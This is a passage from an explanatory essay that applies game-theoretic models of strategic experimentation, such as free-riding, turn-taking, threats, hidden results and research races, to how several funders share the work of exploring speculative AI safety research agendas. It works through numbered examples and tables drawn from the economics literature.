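Sharing the work more evenly speeds up learning. A funder will explore alongside another only if its own prospects are good enough, and having to do most of the later work worsens those prospects, so it drops out early. If the two take turns often enough to share the later work equally, both keep exploring until the belief falls to 26.9%, and the whole process takes 4.3 years instead of 4.5. The gain is small in this case, but Keller and colleagues show more generally that, among equilibria with a finite number of turns, the players' total payoff is higher when more of them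 keep exploring at lower beliefs.

Turn-taking improves much more on the symmetric equilibrium. In the five-funder example, exactly one funder explores at a time, so exploration proceeds at one full budget a year, and the funders' shared belief falls from 25% to 1/7 in three and a half years. Under the symmetric equilibrium, the five funders had done only about half as much exploration after ten years.

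If one of the five funders did all the exploring, it would expect an average return of 1.104 a year, the same as with no partners, while the other four would expect 1.215. The exploring funder would do slightly worse than in the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone expects 1.115. But if the five swap roles often, each can expect about 1.19. Only the funder with the last turn would then prefer the symmetric equilibrium, and only when the belief is already close to 1/7.

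Keller and Rady explain why funders can sustain more exploration by taking turns than by splitting it. In the symmetric equilibrium, all funders explore more when the belief is higher. A funder that holds back slows the fall in the belief, so the others explore more than they otherwise would, which rewards it for holding back. When funders take turns, one that stops during its turn leaves the belief unchanged. The next funder starts only once the belief has fallen further, so the one that stopped just delays its own free ride.

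Taking turns does not change how much the five funders explore in total, as long as the number of turns is finite. The funder with the last turn knows that nobody will explore after it, so it stops exploring at the point where a lone funder would.

When successes are only suggestive, taking the last turn is less of a sacrifice, because a success would bring the others back while there is still something to learn. Keller and Rady construct schedules under which every player does better than in the symmetric equilibrium and exploration continues until belief is somewhat lower. They also consider rewarding the player who takes the last turn by letting it do better than its partner after a success. In their two-player example, the rewarded player explored for longer, but the other dropped out sooner, and the belief at which it did so moved about five times as far as the belief at which exploration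 ended. Average payoffs rose at low beliefs and fell at high ones.

Exploration does not go below 1/7 because there is a last turn. Keller and colleagues remove the last turn by having players take shorter and shorter turns, infinitely many of them within a finite time. A funder gives up little in each short turn, and the turns that others take afterwards make up for it. If a funder skips its turn, the belief never falls to the level at which the next funder is due to start, and all exploration ends. Funders don't have to keep track of who did what, because they can tell from the belief alone whether the work has been done.

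Funders who did this could keep exploring until their belief was arbitrarily close to, but still above, the efficient cut-off of 1/23. They would then miss little more than 14% of good agendas, instead of 50%. Exploration would be slower, because only one funder explores at a time. Moving from a belief of 1/7 to 1/23 takes six and a half funder-years, so it would take them six and a half years, compared with 1.3 years for five funders exploring at full speed.

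Hörner, Klein and Rady object that this equilibrium exists only in continuous time and disappears when players can change their choices only at set intervals, however short. Funders face such intervals because they decide at board meetings or in grant rounds. Any finite amount of exploration then ends with some funder's last turn, and that funder has no reason to explore below the cut-off it would use alone. When breakthroughs are decisive and time comes in steps, no equilibrium has any exploration below that cut-off, even if players can respond to one another's past behaviour. The construction therefore helps explain why the last turn matters, but real funders could not carry it out.

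### Threatening to stop

Funders in a Markov equilibrium ignore who explored and who did not, except as it affects the belief. Real funders can notice when a partner has not done its share, and can react. Hörner, Klein and Rady therefore drop the Markov restriction and study a game in which players choose at regular dates and can base each choice on what everyone did at earlier dates. They ask what is possible as the interval between dates becomes very short.

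Every funder explores with a full budget while the belief is above an agreed threshold. If anyone holds back, they all stop exploring, except at very high beliefs. After a random time, they return to the original rule. This kind of common cut-off fails in a Markov equilibrium, but it works here because of the threat to stop exploring.

As before, a year of exploration at the efficient cut-off of 1/23 costs one of the five funders 0.87 and brings it only 0.17. If the other four will stop when it stops, however, it must choose between five funder-years of exploration and none. Five funder-years bring it an expected 0.87, which just covers its own cost. The threat therefore makes each funder compare the same cost and benefit that a group acting together would.

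However, the other four must be willing to stop, and that depends on the type of evidence. When evidence is gradual, any good news that follows a funder's defection raises the belief only slightly. The belief is still in the range where no funder wants to explore alone, so each one's best reply is to stop if the rest stop. The defector then loses all the exploration it hoped to benefit from.

Frequent decisions also help. If funders decide four times as often, holding back once saves a funder only a quarter of the cost, but the typical random movement in the belief between decisions falls only by half. When decisions are frequent enough, the chance of good news that the defector gives up is worth more than the cost it saves. Hörner, Klein and Rady prove that if returns include any continuous, noisy component that carries information, as in Bolton and Harris's model, some equilibria come arbitrarily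 close to full efficiency.

If a single breakthrough proves that the agenda is good, the other funders cannot credibly threaten to punish one that holds back just before exploration is due to end. Suppose one of the five funders considers holding back at that point. If nobody has a breakthrough, they will all stop anyway. If another funder has one, everyone will fund the agenda from then on, since giving up a good return just to punish someone would make no sense. Either way, the defector loses only its own chance of a breakthrough. A lone funder weighs that same chance against the cost, so the group cannot continue below 1/7.

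At higher beliefs, a defector still has future exploration to lose, so the threat of losing it deters free-riding. All five funders can explore with their full budgets until the belief is very close to 1/7. Starting from a belief of 25%, they finish exploring in about 0.7 years, but they still abandon half of all good agendas.

The next table compares the possibilities in the five-funder example. Returns are averages per funder, on the same scale as the safe option's return of 1 a year.

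| How the funders behave | Belief at which they stop | Years until they stop | Good agendas abandoned | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funder with no partners | 14.3% | 3.5 | 50% | 1.104 |
| All split their budgets (symmetric equilibrium) | 14.3%, never quite reached | no end | 50% in the long run | 1.115 |
| A finite number of turns | 14.3% | 3.5 | 50% | 1.193 |
| Threats | 14.3% | 0.7 | 50% | 1.217 |
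| Endless, ever shorter turns | just above 4.3% | about 10 | about 14% | about 1.25 |
| Full cooperation | 4.3% | 2.0 | 14% | 1.309 |

Exploration is five times as fast with threats as with turn-taking, but the expected return is only 0.02 higher. Continuing to explore until the efficient cut-off would add another 0.09. At a discount rate of 10%, these funders lose more by stopping too early than by learning slowly, unless they slow down as much as in the symmetric equilibrium.

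Suggestive successes fall between the two extremes. The table below shows the cut-offs for the five-player case described earlier, where a success multiplies the odds by five. The last column assumes a starting belief of 60%.

| How the funders behave | Cut-off | Good agendas abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| One funder with no partners | 45.5% | 56% |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 45.0% | 55% |
| Best equilibrium with threats | 39.9% | 44% |
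| Full cooperation | 27.0% | 25% |

Threats reduce free-riding much more than encouragement does here, but they do not restore efficiency. At a belief of 27%, a success would raise the belief to 65%. A funder would then explore even if all the others refused to, so their threat to stop would not deter free-riding much. Full efficiency requires that a success at the efficient cut-off leave the belief below the lone funder's cut-off. Hörner, Klein and Rady show that this is impossible with N funders if good agendas produce successes at least N times as often as bad ones. With five funders, full efficiency is therefore impossible if a success multiplies the odds that an agenda is good by five or more.

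Real funders will probably achieve less than these results suggest, because the results hold only when decisions are frequent and every funder can see what the others are doing. If a year passes between grant rounds, the evidence that gradually builds up in that time may move the belief far enough to weaken the threat of punishment, much as a striking success does. A funder that announces a programme and then spends little on it could also escape punishment for some time if the others can't see its spending.

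The same reasoning also supports equilibria in which funders do no better than they would alone, and the theory gives no reason to expect the better equilibria instead. Funders therefore need a shared understanding of the rule, even if no authority enforces it. No single funder gains by exploring while the rest hold back, but the group would gain by forgiving a defector and starting again. Funders that talk to one another may well do that, and a funder that expects forgiveness has less to fear from defecting. The laboratory evidence bears on whether people can sustain the threat to hold back after a defection.

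### What this means for different agendas

Work on interpretability probes gives funders new results every few months, and most of these only slightly change their beliefs about how promising the work is. Threats to withdraw support are therefore better suited to this agenda than to most. If its funders each made their support conditional on the others' support, disclosed their spending, and reviewed their grants often, they might explore almost as much as a single organisation would. Their agreement would have to cover periods of disappointing results, because each funder would then be most tempted to leave the work to the others.

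Attempts to break a safety method may also belong in this group, even though one failure can be decisive. Decisive bad news makes funders less willing to explore, so it gives them no reason to abandon a punishment. Hörner, Klein and Rady conjecture, but do not prove, that efficient equilibria exist in this case too.

The search for a corrigible design is closer to the model with one decisive breakthrough. Years might pass without any result, and then a proof might settle the matter. Its funders could take turns or use threats to get through the early work faster, but they would still give up at the point where each would have given up alone. They would do better if the agenda produced partial results along the way, of a kind that failing agendas also produce occasionally. Each partial result would raise funders' belief that the agenda will succeed without settling the question, and they would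 have some reason to keep one another exploring.

The hardest case is an agenda that starts below the lone funder's cut-off, like the last section's example with a 10% chance of being good. If only a decisive breakthrough can show that it works, none of its funders will take a first turn, and a threat to stop has no effect on funders who have not started. To get such an agenda funded, someone would have to lower a funder's cost of exploring or raise its reward for success.

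## Does sharing results raise or lower exploration?

Sharing results saves funders from repeating one another's failures, but it also lets them explore less and rely on what others find. In the models discussed so far, every funder sees both what the others spend and what they find. When funders see only one of the two, they usually explore more, at least if a single breakthrough proves that an agenda works. This does not always benefit them, because some of the extra exploration repeats trials that another funder has already run.

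### Seeing results but not spending

In *Collaborating* (2011), Bonatti and Hörner study the common project described earlier, in which the first breakthrough benefits everyone equally. Members learn of a breakthrough immediately but cannot see how hard the others work. Foundations would be in this position if they all wanted the same safety method and kept their grants confidential.

Each funder has to decide when to work as well as how much. Let c be the cost of a funder-year and v the value of a breakthrough to each funder, with λ, p and r as before. Putting off a funder-year of work delays its expected net benefit, λpv − c, which costs r(λpv − c) per year of delay. The advantage is that another funder may succeed in the meantime, which would save the cost c. In the symmetric equilibrium the two balance, so

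others' total effort = r(λpv − c) / (λpc)

Suppose there are five funders with a belief of 50%, a breakthrough is worth 20 to each, a funder-year costs 1, and λ and r are 0.2 and 10% as before. In equilibrium, any four of them together put in one budget, so each funder puts in a quarter of its budget and the group puts in 1.25 budgets. Effort shrinks as failures accumulate and approaches zero as the belief nears 25%, where a funder-year is worth what it costs. Adding funders slows the group. At a belief of 50%, two funders would put in 2.0 budgets between them, while a very large group would put in only about 1.0. Bonatti and Hörner likewise find that the delay before a success grows with the size of the team.

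Visible spending would make this worse. As Hörner and Skrzypacz explain, a funder that openly holds back keeps the others more hopeful, so they work harder later, just as in the symmetric equilibrium of the bandit model. In the example, the five funders would put in only 0.28 of a budget at a belief of 50%. The belief would take about 11 years to fall to 40%, compared with less than two years if they could not see each other's spending. The table shows each funder's expected gain from the project.

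| Arrangement | Expected gain per funder (present value) |
|---|---|
| One funder alone | 1.9 |
| Five funders, visible spending | 2.3 |
| Five funders, hidden spending | 4.6 |
| Five funders, full cooperation | 7.0 |

This comparison leaves out threats to stop exploring, which work only if funders can see each other's spending. The result also reverses when the decisive event is a failure, such as someone breaking a safety method. If a funder visibly holds back, a year without a failure is weaker evidence that the method is sound. The other funders then become less confident and work less, which punishes the funder that held back.

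Bonatti and Hörner show that deadlines help because funders cannot keep putting work off, but better monitoring may not help. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a variation in which news of a breakthrough reaches the other player only after a fixed delay, and the players alternate between full exploration and none.

### Seeing grants but not results

If funders published their grants but kept the results private, they would see each other's choices but not the outcomes, much as an oil company can often see a rival's rig without learning what the well found. A funder that has had a success will keep funding the agenda, so a renewed grant gives its partner some reason to think the work succeeded. A funder whose trials have all failed can exploit this by renewing anyway. If its partner then explores, the funder can later tell from the partner's choices whether the partner's trial worked.

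Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, prove that hiding results never reduces exploration in their model. The model is a revised version of the one described earlier in which two players take turns to choose. In every Nash equilibrium, the players run at least as many unsuccessful trials before giving up as they would if results were public. The paper also proves that bluffing cannot sustain exploration forever. If a player would renew whatever its results, its partner learns nothing from the renewals and eventually stops because of its own failures.

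Suppose that each trial costs 1 and that a good agenda has a 30% chance per trial of a success worth 10. Two funders, A and B, both start out believing there is a 32% chance that the agenda is good. In each round A chooses first and then B, and both value a payoff half as much if it comes one round later. With public results, the funders run one trial between them and stop if it fails, although the efficient number of trials is two.

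With hidden results, A runs a trial and B sees only that it did so. B will soon learn A's result from A's next choice, which makes B's own trial less useful. B therefore runs a trial only if it believes the agenda has at least a 29% chance of being good. Its belief is 32%, so it goes ahead. If A's trial failed, A's belief is now 25%. A could renew to make B think the trial had succeeded, but bluffing is never worthwhile when A's belief is below about 26%. A therefore stops, B infers that A failed, and B stops too unless its own trial succeeded. The funders have run the efficient number of trials, two, and the chance of missing a good agenda is 49% instead of 70%.

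Renault and colleagues bound the number of unsuccessful trials for a wider range of cases. The bounds apply if the initial belief is above the lone player's cut-off, nobody randomises, and everyone assumes that a player who stops has had no success. The number of unsuccessful trials is then at least the efficient number minus two and at most twice the efficient number. An earlier version of the paper, from December 2025, put the minimum at the efficient number.

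The players can explore too much because, while both keep renewing, each learns only from its own failures. Each may therefore run almost the whole efficient series by itself, and in some cases the total comes arbitrarily close to twice the efficient number. As of their 2016 survey, Hörner and Skrzypacz knew of no model in which strategic interaction led to too much exploration.

When players are patient, there may be no equilibrium without randomising. If the funders in the example discounted by 10% a round instead of 50%, no such equilibrium would exist for initial beliefs between about 12% and 15%. Players then have to randomise, and they may stop short of the efficient amount of exploration. In one case from Renault and colleagues, the efficient number of trials is two and the players run one, two or three. So for patient funders, the firmer result is that hiding results does not reduce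 exploration.

Even that result depends on funders being able to return to an agenda. *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) studies players who can never return to the risky option once they leave it, as might be true of a funder that closes a programme and loses its specialists. If one player's success makes the other's more likely, public results keep both exploring below the cut-off at which a lone player would stop. Seeing only each other's decisions does not have this effect. A player cannot act on good news that arrives after it leaves, so it must keep exploring to benefit from the other's results.

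### Releasing results on an agreed date

Funders might do better still by withholding results for a while and then sharing them all. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2012) models two players who can see each other's choices but not each other's results, and who can talk freely. A player has no reason to hide a success. It also has no reason to invent one after only failures, because its partner would then fund the option permanently and have nothing further to report.

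In the main construction, both players explore for a set time without reporting anything, then say whether they have had a success. Each sees only its own failures during that time, so its confidence falls more slowly than if it also saw the other's.

Suppose two funders face the payoffs used earlier (a safe return of 1, an average of 3 from a good agenda, and one success every five funder-years) and initially believe there is a 75% chance that the agenda is good. If they cooperated fully and had no successes, they would explore for 8.5 years each and give up at a belief of 9%. With public results, their belief falls below 33% after about four and a half years without a success. From then on, exploring has a lower expected short-run return than the safe option, so each has a reason to leave it to the other. If each funder sees only its own failures, its belief is still 35% after 8.5 years.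 Exploring still has a higher expected short-run return than the safe option, so neither has a reason to stop early. When the two then report their results, their shared belief drops to 9% and both stop at the efficient point.

The delay does not harm these funders, because both would have spent their whole budgets on the agenda in the meantime even if they had known of a success. It would do harm if others were waiting to use the result, as AI companies might be with a safety method.

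This arrangement works only if funders start out optimistic. In the example, their initial belief must be at least 71%, so it would not help the long shots that free-riding harms most. The published version by Heidhues and colleagues (2015) also requires that no single trial be too likely to succeed. The 2012 draft removes the need for optimism when decisions are very frequent, but only if a funder that sees its partner stop exploring believes the partner has succeeded. Heidhues and colleagues concede that readers may find this belief unconvincing. Renault and colleagues rule it out, since a funder that had succeeded would never stop.

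### When one funder knows more

A foundation with specialist staff may start out knowing more about an agenda than its partners. *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2016) models two players, one of whom gets a private early signal of whether the risky option is good. All later spending and results are public.

An informed player with a good signal spends a high share of its budget on exploration. One with a bad signal may do the same for a while, because stopping would reveal the signal and both players would quit. The longer the informed player continues, the more likely the uninformed player thinks it is that the signal was good. This can outweigh the discouraging lack of a breakthrough, so the uninformed player may spend more over time. Its spending has to rise to keep an informed player with a bad signal exploring, because each failure makes that spending less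 valuable to the informed player.

Dong finds that giving a sufficiently precise signal to only one player can make the two better off in total than giving it to both. The uninformed player gains, and so does an informed player with a bad signal. An informed player with a good signal loses, because its partner explores less at first than it would if it knew the signal. The loss is small, because a precise good signal leaves the informed player with little to learn from its partner. For a specialist foundation, this suggests that staying with an agenda may draw in other funders more effectively than publishing its private assessment would. The effect may not last, since *Uncertainty-driven cooperation* (2020) finds in a related model of teamwork that optimism created by manipulating partners' beliefs is short-lived.

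### Paying for information

Learning what another funder found usually takes some staff time, even if the report is free. *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems* (Marlats and Ménager, 2011) adds a communication cost to the two-player model of Keller and colleagues. Marlats and Ménager find that a higher cost leads to more exploration, which is greatest when the cost is so high that the players do not communicate at all.

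With two funders and a belief of 25%, for example, free communication leads to a total of 3.5 funder-years of exploration. Without communication, each funder does 3.5 funder-years if it has no success, for a total of 6.9. This is more than the efficient total of 6.0, but each funder's expected return is slightly lower, at 1.104 a year instead of 1.115 with communication, because each pays for evidence that the other already has and a success helps only the funder that had it.

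Learning is fastest at an intermediate communication cost. Any positive cost prevents the endless slowdown of the symmetric equilibrium, because players stop communicating as the belief nears the cut-off and explore at full speed on their own.

Marlats and Ménager also find that players' payoffs fall as the cost of observing each other rises, but this depends on the rules. In a later version, *Strategic observation with exponential bandits* (Marlats and Ménager, 2021), players choose when to start paying to observe each other and cannot resume after stopping. They explore with their full budgets before they start observing, and end up better off than in the symmetric equilibrium with free observation. A cost can therefore help if it leads funders to explore on their own first.

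The 2011 paper also considers the case where players must pay to share their results, and finds that none do. A player would pay only if it expected useful information in return, and it cannot expect any, for the same reason that this model has no encouragement effect. Agreeing to take part for a fixed period does not help either. Each player would skip its final report to save the cost, so the other would have no reason to send the one before it, and so on back to the start.

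### Researchers who do not hold back

Free-riding is especially tempting when there are many options to compare. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) measures the benefit of free-riding by regret, the total return lost by not always choosing the best option. A learner on its own must keep rechecking every option, so its regret grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. A free-rider that watches one can keep its regret below a fixed bound, however long it plays.

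A free-rider often does not need to see results, because a successful learner chooses the best option most of the time and the free-rider can copy it. Copying fails when the two need different things from an option. The free-rider must then know both what the other learners need and what results they got. A small foundation could follow an experienced one's grants without reading the research, as long as both had the same aims. Jung and colleagues assume that the other learner explores regardless, so they measure the gain from free-riding when someone else is certain to explore.

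Sharing results can also end exploration too early even when no researcher deliberately free-rides. Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, simulated researchers who each use whichever of two methods currently looks better and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. Communities in which everyone saw all the results settled on a method faster but chose the worse one more often.

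For example, suppose a new method works 60% of the time and the standard one is known to work 50% of the time. Five teams each try the new method ten times and drop it if it succeeds less than half the time. A team that sees only its own results drops it with probability 17%, so all five drop it about once in 8,000 cases. If they pool their 50 results, each team's chance of dropping it falls to about 6%, but they all drop it together, and then no one produces the results that would correct the mistake.

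Zollman's later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), uses stomach ulcers as an example. Most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria, and only decades later did researchers revive the idea and show it was right. In the paper's simulations, either limited communication or stubborn initial opinions kept researchers using two competing methods long enough to compare them. When communication was limited and opinions were also stubborn, the community could fail to agree.

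Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, reintroduced incentives. Their simulated scientists sometimes test the option they think is worse. The testing rate that is best for each scientist is lower than the rate that is best for the community, because each can learn from the others' tests. This is the same free-riding as in the bandit models, but their model does not assume that scientists reason about one another's strategies.

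The case for limiting communication is weaker than the case for encouraging risky work. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with other settings. Sparse communication helped only when a small community, little data per study, or nearly equal methods made learning hard. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja (2020), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed several of the model's assumptions and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on them. Learning may well be hard in this way for a speculative research agenda with a few small teams and noisy results, but nobody has calibrated these simulations to such an agenda.

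### Unpublished negative results

The table compares these arrangements with one in which funders see everything at once and for free.

| What funders can see | Effect on exploration | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs but not spending, with a shared benefit | Rises | All funders, unless they could have used threats |
| Grants but not results | Rises or stays the same, and may become excessive | The group can gain until the extra trials cost more than they are worth |
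| Grants at once, results on an agreed date | Rises to the efficient amount if funders start out optimistic | All funders |
| Everything except one funder's early signal | Can rise over time | The uninformed funder, and the informed one if its signal is bad |
| Others' results, at a price | Rises with the price | Nobody in the 2011 model, both players in the 2021 one |
| Only neighbours' results, with no strategic behaviour | Lasts longer when learning is hard | The community is right more often, but takes longer |

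Failed grants often go unreported, and how this affects exploration depends on whether other funders know that the grants existed. If funders publish their grants and announce successes promptly, others can infer from a long silence that a grant probably failed. Funders then become less optimistic about that line of research, much as they would if the failure were public, and free-riding continues as before. In practice, they learn of failures later and with less certainty, because an outsider cannot easily tell a failed project from an unfinished one.

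If the grants are secret as well, each new funder starts without knowing about earlier attempts. Suppose that five funders try the same agenda one after another, each starting with a belief of 25%, and that they announce only successes. Each gives up after 3.5 funder-years without one. The first three do 10.4 funder-years of exploration in total, close to the efficient 10.0 for a group of five, so their ignorance of earlier failures has offset free-riding. But the fourth and fifth funders bring the total to 17.3. The fifth starts with a belief of 25%, although anyone who knew of the four earlier failures would put it at 2%. A careful funder would suspect unreported failures if an agenda had been around for years without a reported success.

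In all of these models, a failure only lowers the belief. A real report on a failed grant may also explain what went wrong, such as an unsuitable test case or a team that lacked a particular skill. That explanation improves the next trial's chance of success and so gives funders a reason to explore further, whereas a bare list of failures mainly gives them a reason to stop. But a report that explains the failure takes longer to write, and as in the model of Marlats and Ménager, most of the benefit goes to other funders. Publication bias at journals therefore only partly explains why negative results are missing. Even if journals accepted every report of a failure, a funder that counted only its own returns would have little reason to pay for one.

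## What changes when funders share goals, differ or compete?

So far, we have assumed that each funder counts only its own returns. But many foundations and government programmes exist to benefit other people, and may welcome a success whoever paid for it. The more funders value one another's returns, the longer they explore, and funders with identical goals have no reason to free-ride. Rivals may explore too much, because each fears that another will make the discovery first. Whether funders explore too little or too much therefore depends largely on how one funder's discovery affects the others.

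### Valuing one another's returns

Suppose each funder values a unit of return on another funder's budget at α times a unit on its own. At α = 0 it cares only about itself, as before. At α = 1 it values the other funders' returns and costs as much as its own. Keller and colleagues do not consider this case, so the following derivation extends their model.

Consider the last funder still exploring, at the belief where it is about to stop. It faces the same cost and the same chance of a breakthrough as a lone funder, and its exploration costs the others nothing. But it now counts their N − 1 gains from a breakthrough at α each, as well as its own in full. It therefore values a breakthrough at m times its own gain, where m = 1 + α(N − 1), and stops when

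s − gp = mλp(g − s)/r

Replacing r/λ with μ and solving for p gives

cut-off = μs / ((μ + m)(g − s) + μs)

This is the cut-off that m cooperating funders would use. With five funders and α = 0.25, m is 2, so the last funder stops where two cooperating funders would.

Exploration also speeds up. In the symmetric equilibrium, a funder that cares about what the others pay gains less from their exploration, so the others have to explore more before it is willing to hold back. The table shows both changes in the five-funder example with a starting belief of 25%.

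| Weight on others' returns (α) | Cut-off | Amount of exploration (funder-years) | Good agendas abandoned | Total exploration at the start, in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 3.5 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 9.1% | 6.0 | 30% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 7.7 | 21% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.3% | 10.0 | 14% | 5.0 |

Even a fairly weak concern for others (α = 0.25) lets funders avoid more than half of the losses that free-riding causes and start almost five times as fast as selfish funders. Concern for others also limits the damage in large groups. Selfish funders abandon good agendas more often than cooperating ones do, by a factor that keeps growing with the number of funders. When α is positive, that factor never exceeds 1/α, which is 4 at α = 0.25.

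The same weight would also be enough to get the first pilot study described earlier funded. That pilot cost 1 and had an expected value of 0.8 to each of two funders. If a funder adds a quarter of the other's benefit to its own, it values the pilot at 1.0 and is just willing to pay for it.

The value of α depends on how a funder views the other's money as well as the other's results. Two foundations may want exactly the same safety method, but if each would rather spend its own savings on causes the other does not value, each still gains when the other pays. They therefore have a reason to free-ride even though they share a goal in the everyday sense. That reason disappears only if each thinks a dollar in the other's hands would do as much good as one in its own.

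### Identical goals without coordination

Funders with identical goals can still fail if they do not know what the others are doing. In the second pilot, a success was worth 15 to each of two funders. The pilot is worth an expected 3 to them jointly and costs 1, so they net 2 if one pays, 1 if both pay and nothing if neither does. If they cannot communicate and behave alike, they do best when each pays with probability 2/3. Neither then pays 11% of the time and both pay 44% of the time. For selfish funders these two figures were reversed. With shared goals, duplicated pilots are therefore a more common problem than missing ones, and the funders still get an average of only 1.33 of the possible 2. They could fix this by communicating, since neither has any reason to mislead the other.

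Differences in belief are harder to fix. Suppose five funders share all their goals, but two give an agenda a 10% chance of being good and three give it 3%. The efficient cut-off is 4.3%, so the two explore while the three think that exploring wastes money, even judged by the goals they all share. The three are not free-riding, so telling them that results are a public good would not change their minds.

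### When funders are unequal

Funders may also differ in what they give up by exploring. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) study two players whose safe options return different amounts. When the difference is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player follows a simple cut-off, and the one with the better safe option explores less. They suggest that this helps explain why innovations often come from start-ups rather than market leaders. In the example used here, a lone funder whose safe option returned 1.5 a year instead of 1 would stop exploring when its belief fell to 25% instead of 14%. A funder with a strong record in an established agenda may therefore be a poor candidate to start a speculative one, even if it has the most expertise.

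Skill has the opposite effect. In the earlier paper by Das and colleagues on players who explore with different success rates, the more productive player always stops last, and the weaker one free-rides at the end. In one numerical case, the weaker player is 90% as productive as the stronger. It stops when its belief falls to 49%, although continuing to 41% would be efficient, and the stronger player stops at 35% instead of 29%. Some specialisation is efficient here because the stronger player learns more for the same sacrifice, but both players stop too soon.

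A large funder has more reason to explore because it captures more of the benefit. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the group member with the most to gain from a public good tends to bear a disproportionate share of its cost, while smaller members contribute little. The bandit model gives a similar result if one funder in the example has three of the five budgets and two funders have one each. A breakthrough raises the return on all three of the large funder's budgets, so it is willing to explore alone until the belief falls to 1/15, or 6.7%. In one equilibrium, it pays for all 7.7 funder-years of exploration and the small funders pay for none, although they hold 40% of the money.

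The small funders free-ride completely in this case, yet the group misses only 21% of good agendas, compared with 50% when five equal funders hold the same total. Concentrating the money helps here for the same reason a shared goal does, because the large funder already takes more of the benefit into account. An unequal division of the cost is therefore poor evidence of too little exploration.

Funders may also disagree about which agenda will succeed. Klein's *Learning and Experimentation in Strategic Bandit Problems* (2010) includes a chapter, written with Sven Rady, on two players who back opposite hypotheses. For example, one drug company might think that a virus causes a disease while another suspects a bacterium. If exactly one of them is right, each failure by one company makes the other more confident in its own hypothesis. One of the hypotheses then always has at least a 50% chance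 of being right, far above the cut-off of 1/7 for the payoffs used here, so at least one company continues until the answer is known.

Klein and Rady prove that the probability of never learning the truth is then the same as under efficient exploration, so free-riding can delay the answer but does not prevent it. This result depends on one of the hypotheses being right. Two approaches to making AI systems safe could both fail, so the failure of one would be little evidence for the other.

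### Racing to be first

In all the examples so far, a discovery benefited everyone. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2023) generalises the model of Keller and colleagues by letting a breakthrough affect the player who makes it differently from the others. If the others benefit, each player leaves some of the work to the rest, and exploration is too low. If the others end up worse off than before, each player explores partly to avoid losing, and exploration is too high. Exploration is efficient only if a breakthrough leaves the losers exactly as well off as they were. Both problems get worse with more players.

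This condition does not depend on the size of the winner's reward. A larger reward, with the losers' payoffs unchanged, makes each player explore for longer, but it also makes exploration more valuable to the group. A selfish player ignores the effect of its success on everyone else.

In the five-funder example, a breakthrough is worth 115 to the group in present value. The funder that makes it collects a first payout of 15, and each of the five funders then gains 20 from higher returns. The first four rows of the next table show where funders stop, according to Wu's formulas, when the same total of 115 is divided in different ways.

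| Effect of a breakthrough | Gain to the discoverer | Gain to each other funder | Efficient cut-off | Cut-off when funders decide separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gain equally | 23 | 23 | 4.3% | 21.7% |
| All can use the result, and the discoverer keeps the first payout | 35 | 20 | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| The others are unaffected | 115 | 0 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| The others lose their safe return | 155 | −10 | 4.3% | 3.0–3.2% |
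| The others lose their safe return, and the group gains only 15 | 55 | −10 | 33.3% | 7.7–9.1% |

When the discovery is very valuable to the group, as in the fourth row, a race does little harm. The funders spend 11.5 to 11.8 funder-years before giving up, compared with an efficient 10.0. A race does much more harm in the last row, because most of the winner's gain comes from the losers. At a starting belief of 25%, a group acting together would not fund this agenda, but competing funders spend six or seven funder-years on it.

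In Wu's patent example, how strictly courts enforce a patent determines whether a discovery helps or harms the discoverer's rivals. Priority in science may work similarly. A research team that comes second can lose the credit for years of work, while its funder still learns the answer. Teams working on the same agenda may therefore race one another while their funders wait for others to explore first. Extra money for a crowded topic could fund more racing without reducing funders' reluctance to open a new one.

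### Duplicated work

The safe option in Wu's model is an unrelated source of income, but competitors may instead choose between two routes to the same discovery. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, study two firms in a patent race, each choosing at every moment between an established research method and an innovative one that may not work. If the firms are equally good at using the innovative method, they make the choices that would maximise their joint profit, however large the reward for being first. If one is better at it, any reward for being first leads them to duplicate more work on the innovative method than would maximise their joint profit.

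For example, suppose the established method succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the innovative method, if good, succeeds at 0.3 a year for the stronger firm and 0.2 for the weaker one. Based on success rates alone, the stronger firm should use the innovative method while its belief that the method is good is above 1/3, and the weaker firm while its belief is above 1/2. If the two maximised their joint profit, the weaker firm would stop while the belief was still somewhat above 1/2, because its failures lower the shared belief and make the stronger firm give up sooner.

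Under strong patents, the weaker firm continues below 1/2, accepting a lower success rate for itself to discourage its rival. Under weak patents, it stops above 1/2, but still later than under the joint plan. Das and Klein find that discoveries come soonest at an intermediate level of patent protection, where the weaker firm switches at 1/2.

Rivals also have a reason to conceal dead ends. Das and Klein describe a model by Akcigit and Liu in which a firm that privately discovers a dead end may keep quiet, because it benefits while its competitor wastes resources there. Firms may then repeat failures and abandon promising work early. A funder with shared goals would report the dead end at once, and a merely selfish one would have no particular reason to hide it.

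### Optimistic and pessimistic starts

Duplication can occur even if nobody gains from being first. *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) models two oil firms with leases on neighbouring tracts. Each has a seismic survey that the other cannot see and two periods to drill before its lease expires. If one firm drills, the other learns whether there is oil. In the model, the firms tend to drill too much if they think the area is promising and too little if they think their leases are marginal.

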